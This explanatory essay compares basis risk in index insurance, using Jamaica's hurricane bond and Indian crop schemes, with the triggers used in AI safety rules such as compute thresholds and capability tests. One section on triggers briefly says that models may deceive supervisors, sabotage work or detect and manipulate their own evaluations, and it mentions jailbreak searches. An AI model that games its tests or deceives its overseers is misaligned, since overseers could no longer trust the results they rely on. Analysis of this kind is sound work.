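# Basis risk in AI safety evaluation: how far a measurable trigger can diverge from the harm it stands in for

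## Index insurance, basis risk and the triggers used in AI safety

Basis risk is the risk that a measurement will diverge from the loss it stands in for. The term comes from financial markets, where a trader who protects one asset with a contract on another bears the risk that the two prices will not move together. Insurers use it for contracts that pay out according to rainfall, wind speed or air pressure rather than the damage itself. Many safety rules for artificial intelligence also rely on stand-in measurements. They require a developer to add safeguards when a test score or quantity of computation reaches a set level, because the safeguards are meant to prevent the harm and so cannot wait until it is measured. Insurers have worked on the problem for longer, and a bond that covered Jamaica against hurricanes shows how it arises.

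### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Investors in a catastrophe bond pay the principal up front and earn interest on it. If a defined disaster strikes, they lose some or all of the principal, which goes to the sponsor. The World Bank (2024) issued such a bond for Jamaica in April 2024. It provided $150 million of cover against named storms and was due to mature in December 2027. Investors earned 7 per cent a year for bearing the risk, on top of a floating interest rate.

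The trigger depended on a storm's path and central pressure, not on the damage it caused. Central pressure is the air pressure in the middle of a storm, and it falls as the storm strengthens. A grid split Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. Jamaica would get money only if a storm's centre crossed a box while its central pressure was at or below that box's threshold.

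Hurricane Beryl's centre passed 15 to 20 nautical miles off Jamaica's south coast on 3 July 2024, and the storm caused four deaths there, according to *Hurricane Beryl*, the official report of the US National Hurricane Center (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025). Officials declared the whole island a disaster area, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). The bond divided the map into boxes and would pay only if the storm's central pressure was at or below the threshold for a box it crossed. According to an early reading of the storm track in Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, Beryl crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Its pressure when closest to the island was 959, and the next box had a threshold of 960. Conor Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis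 for the Centre for Disaster Protection, calculates that a track 15 kilometres further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have released at least $45 million.

Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm on record to strike Jamaica, made landfall on 28 October 2025. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, used the National Hurricane Center's data on the storm's pressure and path and concluded that Jamaica was due the full payout of $150 million (World Bank, 2025). The planning institute estimated the storm's cost at $12.2 billion, or 56.7 per cent of a year's GDP (Jamaica Observer, 2026), so the payout was little more than 1 per cent of the cost.

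### Why anyone insures an index

Ordinary insurance, called indemnity insurance, pays for the damage the policyholder has suffered, so somebody has to inspect the damage and put a figure on it. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays when an agreed index crosses an agreed threshold. The index might be rain at a weather station, the average crop yield of a district or the greenness of pasture in satellite images. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, notes that international accounting standards class a weather contract of this sort as a derivative rather than insurance, because the buyer can collect without having lost anything.

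The usual case for index insurance begins with cost. Sending an assessor to every smallholding is expensive when each policy covers only a small sum. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Issues Paper on Index-based Insurances, particularly in Inclusive Insurance Markets* (2018) makes this point for low-income markets in particular. With index insurance, a reading from one weather station can settle thousands of claims.

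Speed is another attraction. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that the Melissa payout was confirmed nine days after landfall. That speed depends on how soon the index data is available. Artemis understood that the Jamaican bond used track data that forecasters release almost at once, whereas some older bonds relied on a reanalysed track that took weeks to arrive. Using the earlier data leaves less room to correct a mistake.

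Index insurance also reduces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A farmer with indemnity cover has less reason to save a struggling crop, but one with rainfall cover has as much reason as before, because the payout depends only on rainfall, which the farmer can't influence. The IAIS reports the view that an index individuals can't influence virtually eliminates moral hazard, but adds that some may remain where people could influence the data behind the index.

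The drawback of index insurance is basis risk. Catastrophe bonds make the trade-off explicit, because a sponsor can choose a trigger anywhere between its actual losses and a purely physical measurement. According to *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), sponsors tend to prefer a trigger on their actual losses, which minimizes basis risk, while a physical measurement gives investors something they can check for themselves.

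### Four outcomes, and the argument over Beryl

Clarke gives the example of a farmer who loses her whole crop to pests, or to weather that hit only her land, while the weather station records a good season. She gets no payout, and because she paid the premium, she is worse off than if she had never bought the policy. This outcome is a miss. In a false alarm, the station records a drought but a few local showers save the crop, and the farmer is paid anyway. A loss with a payout is a hit, and when there is neither, the trigger has correctly not fired. *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* (2024) scores a miss as minus one, a false alarm as plus one and the other two outcomes as zero. The mathematics of basis risk starts from the probability of each outcome.

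A yes-or-no score ignores amounts, so *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) surveys measures that compare the size of the loss with the size of the payout. Hurricane Melissa counts as a hit because it caused damage and triggered a payout, but the payout left nearly all the damage uncovered. This shortfall arose because Jamaica had bought only $150 million of cover from investors, not because the trigger failed.

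Beryl is harder to classify. The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, treats it as a plain case of basis risk, with significant damage on the ground and no payout. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) criticises the pressure condition as "extremely specific". Meenan disagrees with such criticism and argues that the bond should not have paid. Jamaica bought it for rare disasters, and the modelled chance of any payout was 2.34 per cent a year, or about one year in 42. Measured by cost relative to GDP, Beryl was only about the fifth-worst storm in 25 years. The finance ministry said afterwards that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. Jamaica could also draw on $26.9 million from a regional insurance pool and a $207 million credit line, against a cost to the government that Meenan puts between $85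 million and $200 million.

Meenan makes a good case, but it relies on a loss estimate of about $200 million, or 1.1 per cent of GDP, which may be too low. That figure matches the planning institute's estimate in the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024), but Beven and colleagues later gave $995 million. If they are right, Beryl cost something like 5.5 per cent of GDP, about twice the 2.6 per cent that Meenan gives for Hurricane Dean in 2007, and it moves well up the ranking. Even then, the worst storm in 25 years need not be a one-in-42-year storm, and a 25-year record is too short to tell, as Meenan more or less concedes.

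The dispute shows that nobody can count misses before specifying the target harm, which is the loss the trigger stands for. Beryl was a miss if the target was any heavy hurricane damage, but non-payment was probably correct if the target was damage on a scale Jamaica should expect once in 42 years. The IAIS has seen the same confusion among farmers, some of whom blamed basis risk when the cause was a high trigger level that worked like the deductible on an ordinary policy. One scheme responded by offering a second, lower trigger at a higher premium, which made it obvious that the standard cover was only for very bad years. Jamaica has since changed its trigger level. The World Bank put the chance of a payout on the $200 million replacement bond of May 2026 at 3.86 per cent a year, about one year in 26, although a different firm did the modelling and this may not be strictly comparable with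 the one-in-42 figure.

### The same form in AI safety

A trigger is a measurable condition with a fixed response attached. In insurance the response is money, and in AI safety it is more often a legal duty, a safeguard or a pause. A compute threshold, which current laws already use, places duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold commits a developer to stronger safeguards once tests indicate that a model has reached some level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. AI insurance could pay out after an incident at a large model provider, such as an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model.

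In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare six structures the market might use to cover a failure that hits many businesses at once because they all depend on the same few models. One is a catastrophe bond. They conclude that no such bond has formed because it has no accepted trigger, since an outage or a withdrawn model may bear little relation to what insurers end up paying. There is no obvious scale for the severity of a failure such as a model giving bad answers to one class of question, whereas a hurricane comes from outside the market and does damage that grows with its measurable intensity.

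*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes catastrophe bonds in a hypothetical tower of cover for AI catastrophes, but warns that frontier companies know far more than the market does, so someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry liability insurance for specific catastrophic harms. Liability cover responds to the harm itself, so it largely avoids basis risk, but it pays more slowly than index insurance because somebody must first establish who caused the loss and how large it was.

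The arguments from cost and speed apply fairly well to safety rules. Counting arithmetic operations is much cheaper than tracing what a model has done in the world, and a test can produce a result before the model is released to the public. The comparison with rainfall insurance fails in other respects.

### Where safety triggers differ

Most insurance triggers respond to something that has already happened. The IAIS mentions some newer products that pay in anticipation of an event, but nobody had to decide what the bond owed until Beryl had passed. A safety trigger usually has to act before the harm. Unlike a payout, which has no effect on the storm, a safeguard changes what happens next, and this makes false alarms hard to identify. If a developer restricts a model after a worrying test and no disaster follows, the restriction may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous,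 and the record looks the same either way. False alarms in safety therefore have to include cases where no harm would have occurred even without the response, and nobody can observe those directly. Misses are more visible, provided someone traces the harm back to the model, but they are also harder to put right. Jamaica could borrow and rebuild after Beryl, but a safeguard that arrives after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

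The second difference is who controls the measurement. Jamaica could not lower the air pressure in the eye of a hurricane, a US agency took the readings, and an outside firm did the calculations. An AI developer often chooses the tests, runs them and reports the score. The incentives are also reversed. A farmer gains when the trigger fires, so a farmer who could tamper with the rain gauge would cause false alarms. A developer who faces expensive safeguards gains when the trigger does not fire, so its influence over the measurement will tend to cause misses.

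Moral hazard in AI insurance depends largely on who buys the cover. Leung and colleagues rate it as low for insurers that might sponsor a bond against a provider's failure, because those insurers do not control the provider. The provider, however, decides whether to withdraw a faulty model, so a payout triggered by a withdrawal would depend on the provider's own decision. The provider also writes the status pages and incident reports that outsiders would use to estimate how often failures happen.

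The worst harms have few or no past cases. The simplest way to gauge basis risk is a back test, which compares the payouts a contract would have made in past years with the losses people suffered. Even in Jamaica, which has a long record of hurricanes, 25 years of losses were not enough to establish how rare a storm like Beryl is. No such record exists for a catastrophe that a frontier model might cause. Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds for AI to become plausible only once the market has enough incident data to define a trigger. Insurers can wait for that data, but the designers of a safety rule for catastrophic harm cannot, because the data would consist of the events the rule exists to prevent. They have to set the threshold first and defend the link between index and harm with indirect evidence.

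## The four outcomes of a trigger and their probabilities

Three probabilities are enough to describe how well a yes-or-no trigger matches a yes-or-no loss. In Clarke's theory of index insurance, p is the probability that the buyer suffers a loss, q is the probability that the trigger is met, and r is the probability of a miss. Together they fill in a table of the four outcomes:

| | Trigger not met | Trigger met | Total |
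|---|---|---|---|
| **No loss** | 1 − q − r | q + r − p (false alarm) | 1 − p |
| **Loss** | r (miss) | p − r (hit) | p |
| **Total** | 1 − q | q | 1 |

Losses have probability p and unpaid losses have probability r, so hits have probability p − r. The insurer pays with probability q, for either a hit or a false alarm, so false alarms have probability q − (p − r) = q + r − p.

If p and q stay fixed, r is the only number that can change, so Clarke uses it as his measure of basis risk. Raising r by one percentage point adds a point each of misses and false alarms, because a payment that is no longer made in a year with a loss has to be made in a year without one. There is also a lower limit on r. If a trigger is met in 2 per cent of years and losses happen in 5 per cent, at least 3 per cent of years will be misses, however good the index is.

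### When a trigger carries information

If an insurer ignored the weather and paid out by lottery in a share q of years, a loss would go unpaid with probability 1 − q, so the probability of a miss would be p(1 − q). Clarke requires r < p(1 − q), so misses must be rarer than under the lottery.

The condition r < p(1 − q) implies that p − r > pq, and dividing both sides by q gives (p − r)/q > p. The left-hand side is the probability of a loss given that the trigger has been met, so a trigger is informative only if meeting it makes a loss more likely.

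This is a weak requirement, but a test can fail it while appearing to work well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of acceptable ones, its result is no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Published attack success rates can't distinguish these cases because they leave out the attack's success rate against acceptable models.

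### Nine years of Indian crop insurance

Few index insurance schemes have enough data to fill in the table. India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme, which covered more than nine million farmers in 2010–11, is an exception. In *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India*, Clarke, Mahul and colleagues (2012) studied all 270 products sold in one state in one year, for 12 crops in 13 districts. They applied each product's terms to weather records from 1999 to 2007 to calculate what it would have paid each year, then compared those payouts with the subdistrict's average crop yields.

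Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, sorted the 2,430 results into four groups. Each result is for one product in one year, although they call the cases farmers. A bad year is one when the yield was 30 per cent of its average or less. A payment counts as significant only if it was larger than the commercial premium, the full price of the policy before any subsidy.

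| | No significant payment | Significant payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good year** | 1,481 | 801 | 2,282 |
| **Bad year** | 75 | 73 | 148 |
| **Total** | 1,556 | 874 | 2,430 |

Dividing by 2,430 gives p = 6.1 per cent, q = 36.0 per cent and r = 3.1 per cent. Morsink and colleagues calculate the miss rate, and the same counts yield three other useful figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
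|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (bad years without a significant payment) | 75 / 148 | 51% |
| False-alarm rate (good years with a significant payment) | 801 / 2,282 | 35% |
| Chance of a bad year when the trigger is met | 73 / 874 | 8.4% |
| Chance of a bad year when it is not met | 75 / 1,556 | 4.8% |

A farmer who fears a failed harvest needs to know the miss rate, while an official who knows only that a payment has gone out needs the 8.4 per cent chance that the harvest has failed. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. Only 35 per cent of good years brought a significant payment, but good years were so much more common than bad ones that they accounted for 92 per cent of significant payments.

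The policies did pass the test for information. Across 270 products and nine years of weather data, they missed 75 of the 148 bad years, whereas a lottery making the same number of payments would have missed about 95.

The 51 per cent depends on what counts as a payment. The table treats a farmer who got back less than the price of the policy as a miss. Morsink and colleagues also fitted a curve to the data, counting payments of any size, and put the chance of receiving nothing at 33 per cent when the yield was 30 per cent of average, though the two methods differ in other ways as well. *Index insurance and basis risk* (Lichtenberg and Iglesias, 2022) cites studies from the United States, Argentina, Poland, the Sahel and elsewhere in which farmers with significant losses had a 16 to 36 per cent chance of receiving nothing.

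Problems with the Indian yield data could make the measured miss rate too high or too low. According to Clarke and colleagues, the yields came from sample harvests that had also decided payouts under an older insurance scheme, and some people may have under-reported them to get paid. That would add false bad years that no weather index could match, making the policies look worse than they were. But subdistrict averages hide farms that failed while their neighbours did well, so most individual farmers probably faced more basis risk than the table shows. The evidence on false alarms is firmer, since there is little sign that anyone over-reported yields. Even when yields were double their average, the policies paid something 45 per cent of the time.

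### Why the most cautious buyer takes no cover

Index insurance can make the worst outcome worse. Suppose a farmer earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and can buy a policy that pays 20 when the trigger is met. At the Indian trigger frequency of 36 per cent, the expected payment is 7.2, so an insurer with no costs could charge a premium of 7.2.

| Outcome | Income without the policy | Income with the policy |
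|---|---|---|
| Miss | 40 | 32.8 |
| Hit | 40 | 52.8 |
| No loss, no payment | 100 | 92.8 |
| False alarm | 100 | 112.8 |

The lowest possible income falls from 40 to 32.8, and the highest rises from 100 to 112.8. Ordinary insurance against the same loss would raise the lowest income, because the farmer would receive a payment in every bad year.

An infinitely cautious buyer judges a policy only by its worst outcome. Here that outcome is a miss, and any amount of cover at any price above zero makes it worse, so the best amount is none. Clarke proves the same thing for less extreme buyers as a limit: as risk aversion grows without bound, the best amount of cover shrinks to zero. (A risk-averse person is one who prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.)

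A buyer who doesn't mind risk will also refuse the policy if it costs more than it pays on average. For the standard families of utility functions, which assign a value to each level of wealth, either nobody buys such a policy or moderately cautious people therefore buy the most.

Clarke offered this to explain a puzzle from field trials. In two Indian states, only 5 to 10 per cent of households in the study areas bought rainfall insurance, although they overwhelmingly named rainfall as the most important risk they faced, and demand seemed lowest among the most risk-averse. Other economists had attributed this to distrust, poor understanding or lack of cash. Clarke accepts that these factors can matter, but his model produces the same pattern even when buyers understand the policy perfectly and can afford it.

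### A limit on the price

The price matters to everyone else too. Let m be the price as a multiple of the expected payment, so that a policy paying 1 when the trigger is met costs qm. At m = 1 the buyer gets back the premium on average, and at m = 1.5 the policy costs half as much again as it returns. Clarke proves that no risk-averse buyer should take any cover if

(p − r)/p ≤ qm.

The left-hand side is the chance of a payment in a bad year, and the right-hand side is the price of one unit of cover. Clarke's proof uses calculus, but there is a shorter route:

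1. Take the bad years alone. Without the policy the buyer has the same income in all of them. Each unit of cover costs qm and pays 1 with probability (p − r)/p. If that probability is no greater than qm, the policy returns no more than it costs, on average, even in the years it is meant for.
2. Now take the good years. Because the trigger carries information, a payment is less likely in good years than in years overall, so its probability is below q. It is more likely in bad years than overall, so q is below (p − r)/p, which is itself no greater than qm. In good years, then, the policy returns less than it costs.
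3. In both kinds of year the buyer has swapped a sure income for a gamble with an average no higher than that income. A risk-averse person prefers the sure income, by definition. The policy leaves such a person worse off in bad years and in good years, and therefore worse off altogether.

In the Indian table, the chance of a significant payment in a bad year is 73/148, or 49.3 per cent, and q is 36.0 per cent. The condition takes effect once m reaches 0.493/0.360, or about 1.37. Dividing the chance of a bad year after a payment (8.35 per cent) by the chance in any year (6.09 per cent) gives the same figure. The price limit is therefore the ratio of the chance of loss when the trigger fires to the overall chance of loss, so a trigger that predicts loss only slightly better than chance is worth only slightly more than its expected payment.

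Clarke and colleagues report that claims under the national scheme averaged 65 per cent of commercial premiums over four years, which implies an m of about 1.54, above the limit. But farmers paid only part of the premium and got back about 1.3 rupees for each rupee they paid, so their m was nearer 0.77. On these figures, the policies were worth buying only because of the subsidy. The comparison is rough, because the limit comes from one state and earlier years, and it treats all significant payments as equal. Morsink and colleagues use a measure based on the size of payments, and it comes out almost exactly at break-even, with $1.01 back per dollar of commercial premium when a crop fails.

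Clarke's own limit on m is 1.75, which he derives from 261 pairs of maize yields and simulated payments from 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. Payments there averaged 29.7 per cent of the maximum over all years and 52.0 per cent in the group with the worst yields, and the limit is the ratio of the second figure to the first. Other researchers had estimated m at between 1.75 and 5.26 for seven unsubsidised weather policies sold in India. If those policies tracked losses about as well as the maize policies did, sound financial advice would have been to buy none of them. Even below the limit, under one common family of utility functions, a risk-averse maize farmer should insure at most 9.6 per cent of the largest possible loss at m = 1, and 2.7 per cent at m = 1.25.

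Clarke takes the trigger level as given. Lichtenberg and Iglesias let the farmer choose it, and conclude that risk-averse farmers will often want a stricter trigger, one that pays less often and leaves more losses uncovered, because it makes protection against catastrophe cheaper. This makes sense only if hits fall by a smaller proportion than payments do. Suppose a stricter Indian trigger had halved the significant payments from 874 to 437 and kept 50 of the 73 hits (the 437 and the 50 are invented). The miss rate would rise from 51 to 66 per cent, but the chance that a payment came in a bad year would also rise, from 8.4 to 11.4 per cent, and the price limit would rise from 1.37 to 1.88. A trigger with more misses can therefore be better value, so the miss rate alone isn't enough to rank two triggers.

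### From paying out to taking precautions

The four outcomes, the test for information and the chances of harm with and without an alarm all carry over unchanged to an AI safety trigger that sets off a precaution, provided that p and r refer to the harm that would occur if nobody took the precaution. Somebody who sees the trigger met should act if the chance of harm given the trigger, times the harm that acting would avert, is greater than the cost of acting. With H for the harm averted and C for the cost, the rule is

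(p − r)/q × H > C.

If the trigger is not met, the chance of harm is r/(1 − q), and the same comparison with C/H applies. The trigger is useful for the decision only when the two comparisons give different answers, which happens when C/H lies between r/(1 − q) and (p − r)/q. If C/H is below this range, the precaution is worth taking whatever the test shows, and if it is above, the precaution is not worth taking even when the trigger is met. With the Indian figures, the useful range would run only from 4.8 to 8.4 per cent.

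Kaur's version for releasing AI models is to deploy only if the chance that the model is unsafe, times the loss from a miss, is no more than the chance that it is safe, times the loss from needless delay. The two rules agree if the loss from a miss is defined as the harm minus what the precaution would have cost.

Clarke's premium, wealth and utility are harder to apply to AI safeguards. A policyholder pays the premium in every outcome, but most of the cost of a safeguard arises only when the trigger is met, and only the cost of testing arises every time. Apart from that testing cost, a miss therefore leaves people no worse off than having no trigger, unless somebody relaxed other precautions because the model had passed. An infinitely cautious buyer refuses index cover because paying the premium makes a miss worse than having no cover, and that reason does not apply here. An infinitely cautious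 regulator would still have no use for the trigger, because they would require the safeguard for every model.

Clarke's buyer pays the premium, suffers the loss and collects the payment, so every outcome affects the buyer's wealth. In AI, the developer pays for the safeguard but other people suffer most of the harm, so no one party's wealth reflects all the outcomes. A developer that counts only its own losses will use a smaller H than the public would, and may reject a safeguard that is well worth its cost to society as a whole.

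The rule also has no utility function. It compares averages, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar loss as equal to a certain loss of ten million. A society might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster it could not recover from. It could do so by raising H, but the insurance theorems don't determine by how much.

### Putting numbers on the harm averted

H is less than the total harm, because people cause some of it without AI and no safeguard stops everything. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) break it down for deliberate misuse. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. They subtract the same product for a world without the AI system, add up the differences, and scale the total according to how the developer releases the model.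 The scaling factor is 1 for a model open to the public through a paid interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks each year, a model raises their success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and each success does $10 million of damage. The model adds five successful attacks, or $50 million of damage, a year. If restricting access lowers the release factor from 1 to 0.4, the restriction averts 60 per cent of that damage, so H is $30 million a year. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe the parameter values in their own cyberattack model as illustrative. They offer such calculations to inform the choice of thresholds, not as a rule for releasing models. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any figure.

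### A worked case

Take an invented test for dangerous AI models. One model in a hundred is dangerous, the test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, and it also raises an alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models the counts are:

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| **Dangerous** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 8,930 | 1,070 | 10,000 |

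After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 80/1,070, or 7.5 per cent. With no alarm it is 20/8,930, or 0.22 per cent. The test is far better than the Indian weather policies, which paid out in about half of the bad years and 35 per cent of the good ones. Even so, harm is slightly less likely after an alarm (7.5 per cent) than it was after a payment (8.4 per cent), because dangerous models are rarer in this example than bad years were in India.

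Now suppose that delaying a model to add safeguards costs $20 million. The right decision depends on how much harm the delay would avert if the model were dangerous:

| Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Expected value of acting after an alarm | Expected value of acting with no alarm | Best policy when acting costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $15 million | $0.4 million | Never delay |
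| $1 billion | $75 million | $2.2 million | Delay after an alarm |
| $10 billion | $748 million | $22 million | Always delay |

In the middle row, where $1 billion is at stake, the test is worth having. Never delaying leaves an average of $10 million of avoidable harm per model, and always delaying costs $20 million. Following the test costs about $4.1 million per model, roughly half from delays and half from harm caused by the models it misses. At $10 billion, however, the 0.22 per cent risk that remains after a model passes is enough by itself to justify the delay. The test is as accurate as before, but with this much at stake, a one-in-five miss rate is too high for a pass to justify skipping the safeguards.

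These results assume that one model in a hundred is dangerous. If only one in a thousand is, 8 of the same test's 1,007 alarms are for dangerous models, and the chance of danger after an alarm falls from 7.5 to 0.8 per cent. With $1 billion at stake, the expected value of acting drops to about $8 million, so a $20 million delay is no longer worth it even after an alarm. There are no past catastrophes from which to estimate p, so a developer and a regulator could agree on a test's accuracy and still reasonably disagree about whether an alarm should stop a release.

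## Choosing a trigger and setting its level

A safety rule's trigger can be measured at any point from the planning of a model to the harm it eventually causes. Measuring early is easier and leaves time to act, but much can change before the harm occurs. Measuring later narrows that gap, though the harm may already have happened.

### Six readings, from compute to court

The earliest candidate trigger is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers plan it before the run begins, and an inspector can estimate it from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

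Testers can measure a capability score only once there is a model to test. The score is more closely tied to harm than compute is, because it reflects what the model can do, but it also depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports in its safety policy's history that some early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the effect was probably small. Such omissions lower the score, so careless testing tends to cause misses.

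Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when it has the chance, such as whether it deceives its supervisors or sabotages its assigned work. They matter most for harms that no user intends. Unlike rain measured by a gauge, a model can manipulate its own test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A trigger can also respond to failures of safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Such a trigger covers the model and its safeguards together, but the number of failures found depends on who is looking. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bounties it ran for outside testers of its biological weapons filters between April and September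 2026. A better search finds more failures in the same filter, so the trigger has to specify the search effort as well as the number of failures.

Incidents in use are easy to count, but the count depends on people noticing them and developers reporting them. Damages are available last, often years after the incident, once a court has ruled. They are still an imperfect measure of harm, because people can't sue over a loss they can't trace, and a defendant can't pay more than it has.

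The table compares the six. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Trigger | Speed | Cost | Ease of checking | Openness to manipulation | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Before training | Very low | Fairly easy with hardware records | Hard to fake, easier to sidestep | Very distant |
| **Capability score** | Before release | Moderate to high | Possible if outsiders can rerun the tests | High | Distant |
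| **Behaviour in tests** | Before release | High | Hard | High, by developer or model | Moderate |
| **Failure of safeguards** | Before and after release | High | Possible if outsiders can attack the system | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| **Incidents in use** | After something goes wrong | Low to count, high to investigate | Depends on reporting | Moderate, by under-reporting | Close |
| **Court damages** | Years after the harm | Very high | Easy once there is a judgment | Low | Closest |

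Triggers further down the table are slower but closer to the harm. The triggers most open to manipulation are in the middle, among the tests that developers usually run themselves. Company safety policies rely mainly on those tests.

### The four triggers of catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds offer a similar range of choices, with four standard triggers:

| Bond trigger | What decides the payout | Nearest AI counterpart |
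|---|---|---|
| **Physical measurement** | Wind speed, air pressure or ground shaking | Training compute |
| **Modelled loss** | A computer model's estimate of the damage | Test results combined with a model of how harm would occur |
| **Industry loss** | Total losses of all insurers in the market | Incidents across the AI industry |
| **Actual loss** | The sponsor's own losses | Court damages |

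The match is loose, because bonds pay only after the event. Modelled loss is the most instructive of the four. Before the bond goes on sale, the parties agree on a computer model and a list of insured property. After a storm, they enter its physical measurements into the model, and the output determines the payout. Anterola and colleagues' calculation of misuse damage, which multiplies attempts by success rates and harm, could serve the same purpose in an AI rule. The model's assumptions would then become a source of basis risk themselves.

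*Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (Niakh, 2026) describes a weather index as immune to manipulation. None of the six AI triggers is immune, though compute comes closest.

Cyberattacks, like AI failures, have no simple physical measure, such as wind speed, to use as a trigger. In 2023, the insurers Beazley and AXIS Capital sponsored the first private and the first public catastrophe bonds for cyber risk, and both bonds used the sponsor's actual losses as the trigger. A preventive rule can't do this because it has to take effect before any losses occur.

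### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, both start from compute.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers.

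The Act allows both false alarms and misses to be corrected. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. It can also change the threshold as technology advances.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations including later fine-tuning. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is. A small company with a dangerous model would therefore escape the heavier duties, a gap the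 legislators accepted when they wrote the law.

The state law, SB 53, also puts figures on its target harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses the same term without figures, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A $2 billion cyberattack could therefore count as a miss under the statute but fall outside the harms Anthropic's policy targets.

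### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they make a cheap first stage. Take the earlier worked case, where an invented test caught 80 of 100 dangerous models and raised 990 false alarms. Now suppose that only models above a compute threshold take the test, and that 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones are above it. If the two stages make their errors independently, the results are:

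| | Test alone | Compute filter, then test |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | 10,000 | 1,085 |
| **False alarms** | 990 | 99 |
| **Dangerous models missed** | 20 | 24 |
| **Chance that an alarm is correct** | 7.5% | 43% |

The filter cuts testing and false alarms by about nine-tenths but adds four misses. If each alarm causes a $20 million delay and each dangerous model would do $1 billion of avoidable harm, the filter saves about $18 billion in delays and allows $4 billion of extra harm. At $10 billion per dangerous model, the extra harm is $40 billion, which exceeds the savings. A filter can't catch a dangerous model that the test would have missed, so its own misses add to the test's.

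The main argument against a fixed compute threshold is that it goes out of date. Anthropic's policy illustrates baseline progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of training methods. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, growth in hardware would push many models far behind the leaders above the threshold. Regulators would have to lower it to keep catching models with the same abilities, or raise it to keep catching only the leaders.

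Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in capability. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can gain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the operations, and the training total excludes any extra computation a model uses when answering. Specialised models may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. A 2023 US executive order, which a new administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

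These are strong reasons not to require developers to adopt expensive safeguards on the basis of compute alone. They matter less when the threshold is used only to determine who has to run tests, since a needless test is far less of a burden than a needless delay. Even then, the rule doesn't catch a small but dangerous model unless somebody thinks to look for it.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

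Developers wrote their own frameworks before the EU Act and California's SB 53 existed, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for both laws. Under SB 53, compute and revenue determine which developers must have a framework, and each developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists four:

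- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
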